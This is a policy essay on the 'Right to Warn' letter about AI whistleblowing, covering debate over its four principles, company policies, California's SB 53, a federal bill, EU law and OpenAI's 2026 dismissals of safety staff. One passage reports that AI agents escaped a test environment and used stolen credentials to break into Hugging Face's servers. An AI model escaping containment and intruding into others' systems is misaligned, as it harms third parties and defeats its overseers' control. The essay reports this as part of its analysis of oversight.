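In this case, the third principle, as Saunders reads it, also conflicts with the fourth. The length of a test is confidential but hardly a trade secret, so under the third principle the engineer could publish it on the first day, even with a good channel available. Under the fourth, she would use the channel first. The letter does not establish which principle takes precedence, and many safety concerns would likewise involve confidential information that isn't a trade secret.

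### The dispute over confidential information

Joshua Achiam, then a research scientist at OpenAI, agreed that some form of whistleblower protection has to exist. But in posts on X that Mowshowitz quotes, he called the letter a serious error and said it would in effect give safety staff "carte blanche to make disclosures at will". He thought it would have been enough to request only the freedom to discuss risk without disclosing confidential material.

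"Carte blanche" is wrong for a company with an adequate channel, because the fourth principle would require employees to try that channel first. It was closer to the truth for the industry in June 2024. An adequate channel had to reach regulators and an independent body, and the government had no clear office to take such reports. Employees at most AI companies, and perhaps all of them, would therefore have been free to go straight to the public, each judging for themselves how much they needed to reveal.

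Achiam also warned that leaks from leading AI companies can be "outright dangerous", however good the leaker's intentions. The letter's wording is open to this objection. The third principle protects trade secrets, but the fourth has no such exception, and Saunders confirms that it covers all confidential information related to a concern. An employee worried that a model can plan cyberattacks doesn't need to publish the prompts that make it do so, but the fourth principle discourages this only with the word "unnecessarily". The signatories would have given up very little by adding an explicit exception for material that would itself help someone cause harm.

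The bigger problem with his narrower alternative is that it would not help the engineer in the hypothetical case, because the fact she needs to disclose is confidential. Hilton made this point in general terms. AI companies reassure the public mainly through voluntary commitments, and outsiders have no good way to check whether the companies keep them. An employee who sees a company break one can report it only to that company. If she can discuss risk only in the abstract, she cannot disclose that her own company cut its tests short.

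Achiam's other main objection was about trust. He argued that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if those staff might later block a launch or attack it in public. On X, he called the letter "a massive crack in that foundation", TIME reported. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had sought her views on ethical concerns before launches, knowing that she might delay one, because they did not want to launch with a serious problem and trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience shows that people will invite someone who may object internally, but it is weaker evidence that they would invite someone who may disclose the discussion afterwards. The fourth principle would protect such disclosure, which was what Achiam most feared. He is probably right that such disclosure would make some teams more guarded.

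That drawback has to be weighed against how freely employees could already speak. Achiam wrote that company leaders had long supported public warnings about AGI and objected only to disclosing confidential information. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's exit paperwork, which also forbade criticism based on public facts. Barnes, METR's founder, described how a company can also put subtler pressure on a critic, by becoming less keen to collaborate or by making life harder for the critic's friends who still work there. Promises about contracts or dismissals would do little to prevent that.

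Mowshowitz thought the first three principles should be uncontroversial, though he seemed to doubt that the signatories would achieve the third. He thought the fourth would do more harm than good as written. In his view, companies cannot credibly promise not to retaliate, and the threat of leaks would cause a lot of damage. He preferred strong internal procedures, a regulator able to hear concerns in confidence, and an honour system for emergencies, in which an employee who sees a grave enough danger breaks the rules and accepts the consequences. He still thought it reasonable to ask companies, at a minimum, not to sue or blacklist people who sound the alarm.

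Distinguishing dismissal from lawsuits improves on the letter, which treats all retaliation alike. An employer can hardly go on sharing secrets with someone it no longer trusts, but it does not need to ruin that person financially. The honour system is less convincing, because serious personal consequences would deter frivolous leaks but would also leave leaking mostly to people who are rich or unusually brave, whether or not they know about the worst dangers. Most people who received OpenAI's exit paperwork signed it. Mowshowitz's line between the third and fourth principles is also less clear than he suggests, because on Saunders's reading the third already lets employees publish a good deal of confidential information.

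### What the wording leaves open

The signatories do not define "risk-related". Saunders describes a risk-related concern as an argument that a system is causing harm now or could cause it in future, which would fit a complaint about almost any product. Hilton, at least, wanted the term to be broad, hoping to win over people worried about fairness as well as those worried about catastrophe. That breadth suits a promise to tolerate criticism, but it is much too loose for a promise to tolerate the release of confidential documents.

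The legal standard for federal employees, "substantial and specific danger", is narrower, but it might exclude the people who wrote the letter. Bullock and Arnold expect that it would probably not protect reports of highly speculative future harms, which could easily include Kokotajlo's fears about AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that such a danger may be hard to prove because experts disagree so widely about AI risk. It also describes a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. This would be a better test for the fourth principle than "risk-related", since it covers only catastrophes but doesn't require certainty.

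The letter covers "current and former employees" but not the outside contractors and evaluators who test models for the companies. Some of these contractors and evaluators see the same evidence as employees, under similar confidentiality agreements.

The letter's most serious omission is that it doesn't say who decides whether a process is "adequate" or has "failed". A company will tend to think its hotline is adequate, while an employee whose concern it has rejected will tend to think the process failed. If the company in the hypothetical case replies on the twentieth day that three days of testing were plenty, the engineer has an answer but may reasonably think it is a bad one. Saunders accepts that the principles are not fully precise, and says companies should not retaliate against someone who publicly claims the process has failed. In practice that leaves the decision to the employee,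 as Achiam complained. The independent body in the second principle could decide instead, since it would already have the confidential details and, if properly set up, no stake in the launch.

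## What have companies and lawmakers done in response?

OpenAI replied to the letter at once. Its spokesperson, Lindsey Held, agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", promised to keep engaging with governments and civil society, and pointed to the company's anonymous integrity hotline, according to a New York Times article reprinted by the NZ Herald. Google declined to comment. Held's statement did not accept or reject any of the four principles. OpenAI (2026) dates the hotline's launch to April 2024, before the letter, so it was not a concession to the signatories.

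By then OpenAI had also released most former staff from their non-disparagement clauses. The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* reported that Hilton gave the company credit for this, but wrote on X that employees might still fear being fired and sued for damages if they disclosed anything. Companies and lawmakers have since written many new rules, but it is hard to attribute any one of them to the letter because the scandal over the exit paperwork had already created much of the same pressure.

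### The securities complaint

In June 2024, anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. Their lawyers alleged that OpenAI's contracts illegally stopped employees from taking concerns about safety and corporate accountability to federal regulators (Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements*, 2024). A follow-up letter dated July 1 asked the SEC to penalise the company and tell its employees their rights.

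The complaint was narrower than the signatories' letter. It concerned what employees may tell the government, and the SEC's rules protect people who report possible violations of securities law. Even if it had fully succeeded, it would have done little to help someone worried about a danger that breaks no law.

OpenAI responded that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process, according to heise online's *OpenAI*. That did not address the allegation about regulators. On August 1, Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, wrote to Altman that he was concerned the agreements might be stifling legally protected disclosures to the government (Grassley, 2024). The SEC responded to the complaint, but The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation. No outcome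 appears to be public.

### Company policies

OpenAI published its internal whistleblowing policy in October 2024. It was the first leading AI company to do so, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI). AIWI is a nonprofit that supports AI insiders and campaigns for companies to publish such policies. The first version of OpenAI's policy was three pages long and dealt mainly with misconduct. In January 2026, OpenAI replaced it with a 13-page version that also covers "AI Safety Concerns", meaning any good-faith concern that its technology could harm customers, other people or society.

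The new policy therefore covers risks that break no law. OpenAI (2026) gives non-compliance with its Preparedness Framework as an example. If an engineer saw managers cut short a test promised in that framework, she could report it, and the policy would bar OpenAI from punishing her. She could report anonymously through a hotline whose identifying metadata OpenAI says it cannot access. She could also go to a regulator, the police or Congress without telling the company first, which addresses the main allegation in the securities complaint.

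She could not go to a reporter because OpenAI lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including the media, as misconduct. Only an appendix on European law mentions circumstances in which public disclosure may be protected.

Her concern would also get a weaker review than a complaint about fraud. OpenAI aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days and to give an update within 30. For a safety concern, the compliance team asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and it may pass the matter to senior leaders or a board committee. OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation and sets no deadline for it. But if the managers had intentionally violated the framework, she could report that as misconduct and get the fuller review.

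AIWI had evaluated the old policy and sent OpenAI its criticisms. It found that the new policy wholly or partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations, although OpenAI told AIWI that a revision was already under way. The remaining gaps are serious. The policy provides no appeal, and it is unclear how independent the compliance team is from executives. It is also doubtful that an employee could enforce the promise of no retaliation in court, because American technology companies usually reserve the right to dismiss staff at will. AIWI cites research showing that more than 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involved people who had reported internally. That may partly reflect how many people report internally first, but it is a reason not to assume that an internal channel is safe.

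Anthropic published part of its whistleblowing policy in December 2025, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). That part covers breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for managing catastrophic risks. It can therefore apply to conduct that breaks no law, but it might not cover a danger that the rules fail to anticipate. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* provides for anonymous reports, a choice of recipients, protection from retaliation and quarterly updates to the board.

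The same document has the clearest promise on criticism that any of these companies has published. Anthropic promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage employees, candidates or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. Anyone who does sign an agreement with a non-disparagement clause may still raise safety concerns and disclose that the clause exists, neither of which OpenAI's old exit paperwork allowed.

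Google DeepMind had published no whistleblowing policy by late January 2026, according to AIWI. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) notes that Google's general code of conduct forbids retaliation. But such a general clause leaves it largely unclear whether a researcher may report a dangerous model that breaks no rule.

### California, Washington and Brussels

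California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing a covered employee who reports a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with the power to address it. The largest developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and give their officers and directors quarterly reports.

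SB 53 covers some risks even when no law has been broken, but only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A model that gives dangerous medical advice to one user at a time would probably not qualify.

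The act's definition of a covered employee is narrower still, limited to people whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone on a product team who finds evidence of such a risk may have no protection under the act, and outside contractors have none. Winshell (2025) writes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The title is a fair warning to workers the law leaves out, but "illusion" is too harsh a word for the protection that covered safety staff receive.

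SB 53 also requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which may matter more for those safety staff. If a company skips a test it promised in that framework, it may now be breaking the law, and a covered employee can report the violation without proving that a catastrophe is likely. In 2024, breaking the same promise would usually have been lawful.

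In Congress, Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. They would only need to reasonably believe the danger exists, and could report it to the government or within the company. The bill would also stop employers from using contracts signed in advance to force disputes into private arbitration.

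Sayidali and colleagues consider this the strongest proposal, and point out that courts have not read "substantial and specific" as requiring a catastrophe. That makes the proposal considerably broader than SB 53. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, put nearly identical terms into an amendment to the annual defence bill and extended them to contractors. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions. None of these had become law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August.

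The European Union relies on its general whistleblower directive, which protects people who report breaches of EU law. From August 2026, the directive covers breaches of the EU's AI Act, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protections*. Someone who reports a danger that breaks no law is therefore not protected on that basis alone. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring such a risk may well be a breach.

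EU law also gives more protection to people who go public. It may protect someone who tells the media if an earlier report didn't lead to proper action in time, if the danger to the public is imminent or manifest, or if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or the destruction of evidence. This is close to the letter's fourth principle, and a court, rather than the company or the employee, decides whether a process has failed.

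### The dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine internal records of the incident. Around October 1, it fired three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact at the company; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation; and Jasmine Wang, a program manager.

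OpenAI says all three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. In a statement reported in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), it said that each had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

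The three deny wrongdoing, and each describes a different explanation from the company:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally and without details, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job", he wrote.
- Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as a hint that he had leaked intellectual property. He says he never did.
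- Wang says the reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She had once needed access to the inbox for recruiting, and says she had asked the IT department to remove it but it had not done so.

In a joint letter of October 8, they also denied leaking to The Information, which had reported security concerns about OpenAI's Astra model. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify cutting back its work with METR. That has not happened so far. OpenAI announced agreements to embed METR and three other outside assessors in the company in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November.

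Twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman on October 29 about the firing of "apparent whistleblowers". *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) says OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. The lawmakers asked what the three had shared, with whom, why that justified firing them, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also wanted Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information.

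The lawmakers' letter also repeats a New York Times allegation that two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the allegation, the executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had left this out of its August reply to an earlier letter from Casar. If the report is right, employees used internal channels to raise their concerns and the company did not act on them.

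The lawmakers set a deadline of November 13 for answers to 11 sets of questions. No reply from OpenAI appears to have become public.

Both accounts could be partly true. Under OpenAI's policy, using unauthorised communication channels is misconduct, so the Signal chats might have broken its rules even if they contained nothing secret. But a company can also enforce a rule selectively against people it wants to get rid of. It would help to know whether OpenAI has dismissed other employees for using disappearing messages or for opening an old inbox. OpenAI has not published what information the three mishandled, and the disappearing messages may have left both sides unable to prove what the three discussed.

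Sayidali and colleagues describe a similar dispute from January 2026, when OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections played no part in the firing. Here too, outsiders cannot tell which side is right.

The October case also exposes a gap in the new rules. The "outside authorities" to which OpenAI's staff may always report are all government bodies, and SB 53 is similarly limited. METR and Redwood are private organisations, so a researcher who tells them more than the company has authorised has no clear protection under either. In the opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch and two co-authors (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had signed a voluntary White House accord two days before the dismissals. The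 accord included a commitment to work with an independent evaluator. Koch co-leads AIWI and is hardly neutral, but the practical worry is sound whichever side is right. An evaluator depends on employees answering its questions candidly, and they may now be more cautious.

### Speaking out in 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 went much more smoothly, as far as is publicly known. He wrote on X that AI's developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and the post drew more than 115 million views. He left after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*.

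Coxon's case is only partly similar to Kokotajlo's. Coxon gave up only unvested equity, whereas Kokotajlo's had already vested. Coxon also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but was worried about what competition would lead it to do later. His case suggests that an Anthropic employee can leave and harshly criticise the whole industry, but it doesn't show how the company would treat someone who disclosed a specific failure.

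The same is true of "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed in July 2026. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The "Right to Warn" letter had only 13 signatories, and the current OpenAI employees among them were anonymous. Criticizing the industry's direction had become easier by 2026, but signing was also safer in a large group and didn't require anyone to reveal company secrets. Wang coined the term "pacing", according to NPR's description of the fired researchers' letter, but no public evidence links this to her dismissal.

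### The four principles today

Companies have only partly met the first principle, no ban on criticism, but they have come closer to meeting it than the other principles. OpenAI has dropped the clauses that started the dispute and released most of the people bound by them. Anthropic has made a written promise that covers future agreements. But the letter was addressed to the whole industry, and Google DeepMind has published no comparable commitment.

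The letter's second principle, an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent body, has been partly met. OpenAI and Anthropic now have anonymous channels, and SB 53 requires the largest developers to have one. At OpenAI, the compliance team decides whether the board hears of a safety concern, and at Anthropic, the board gets quarterly updates on possible breaches of one policy. Employees can contact a regulator themselves, but neither company's channel sends reports to one automatically, and there is no independent technical body to receive them.

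The third principle, a culture of open criticism, is partly met at best. Employees voice general fears about AI far more freely than they did in 2024. The signatories also wanted employees to be able to publish concerns that draw on confidential information, as long as they protect trade secrets, but OpenAI still treats unauthorised disclosure as misconduct. The October dismissals have probably made its safety staff more careful about what they say to outsiders, whatever the company's reasons were.

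The fourth principle is unmet. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has promised not to retaliate against an employee who publicly shares confidential information about a risk after other processes have failed, and Google DeepMind has published no such promise. SB 53 does not protect that employee, and the federal bill would not either. EU law sometimes would, if the risk involved a breach of EU law.
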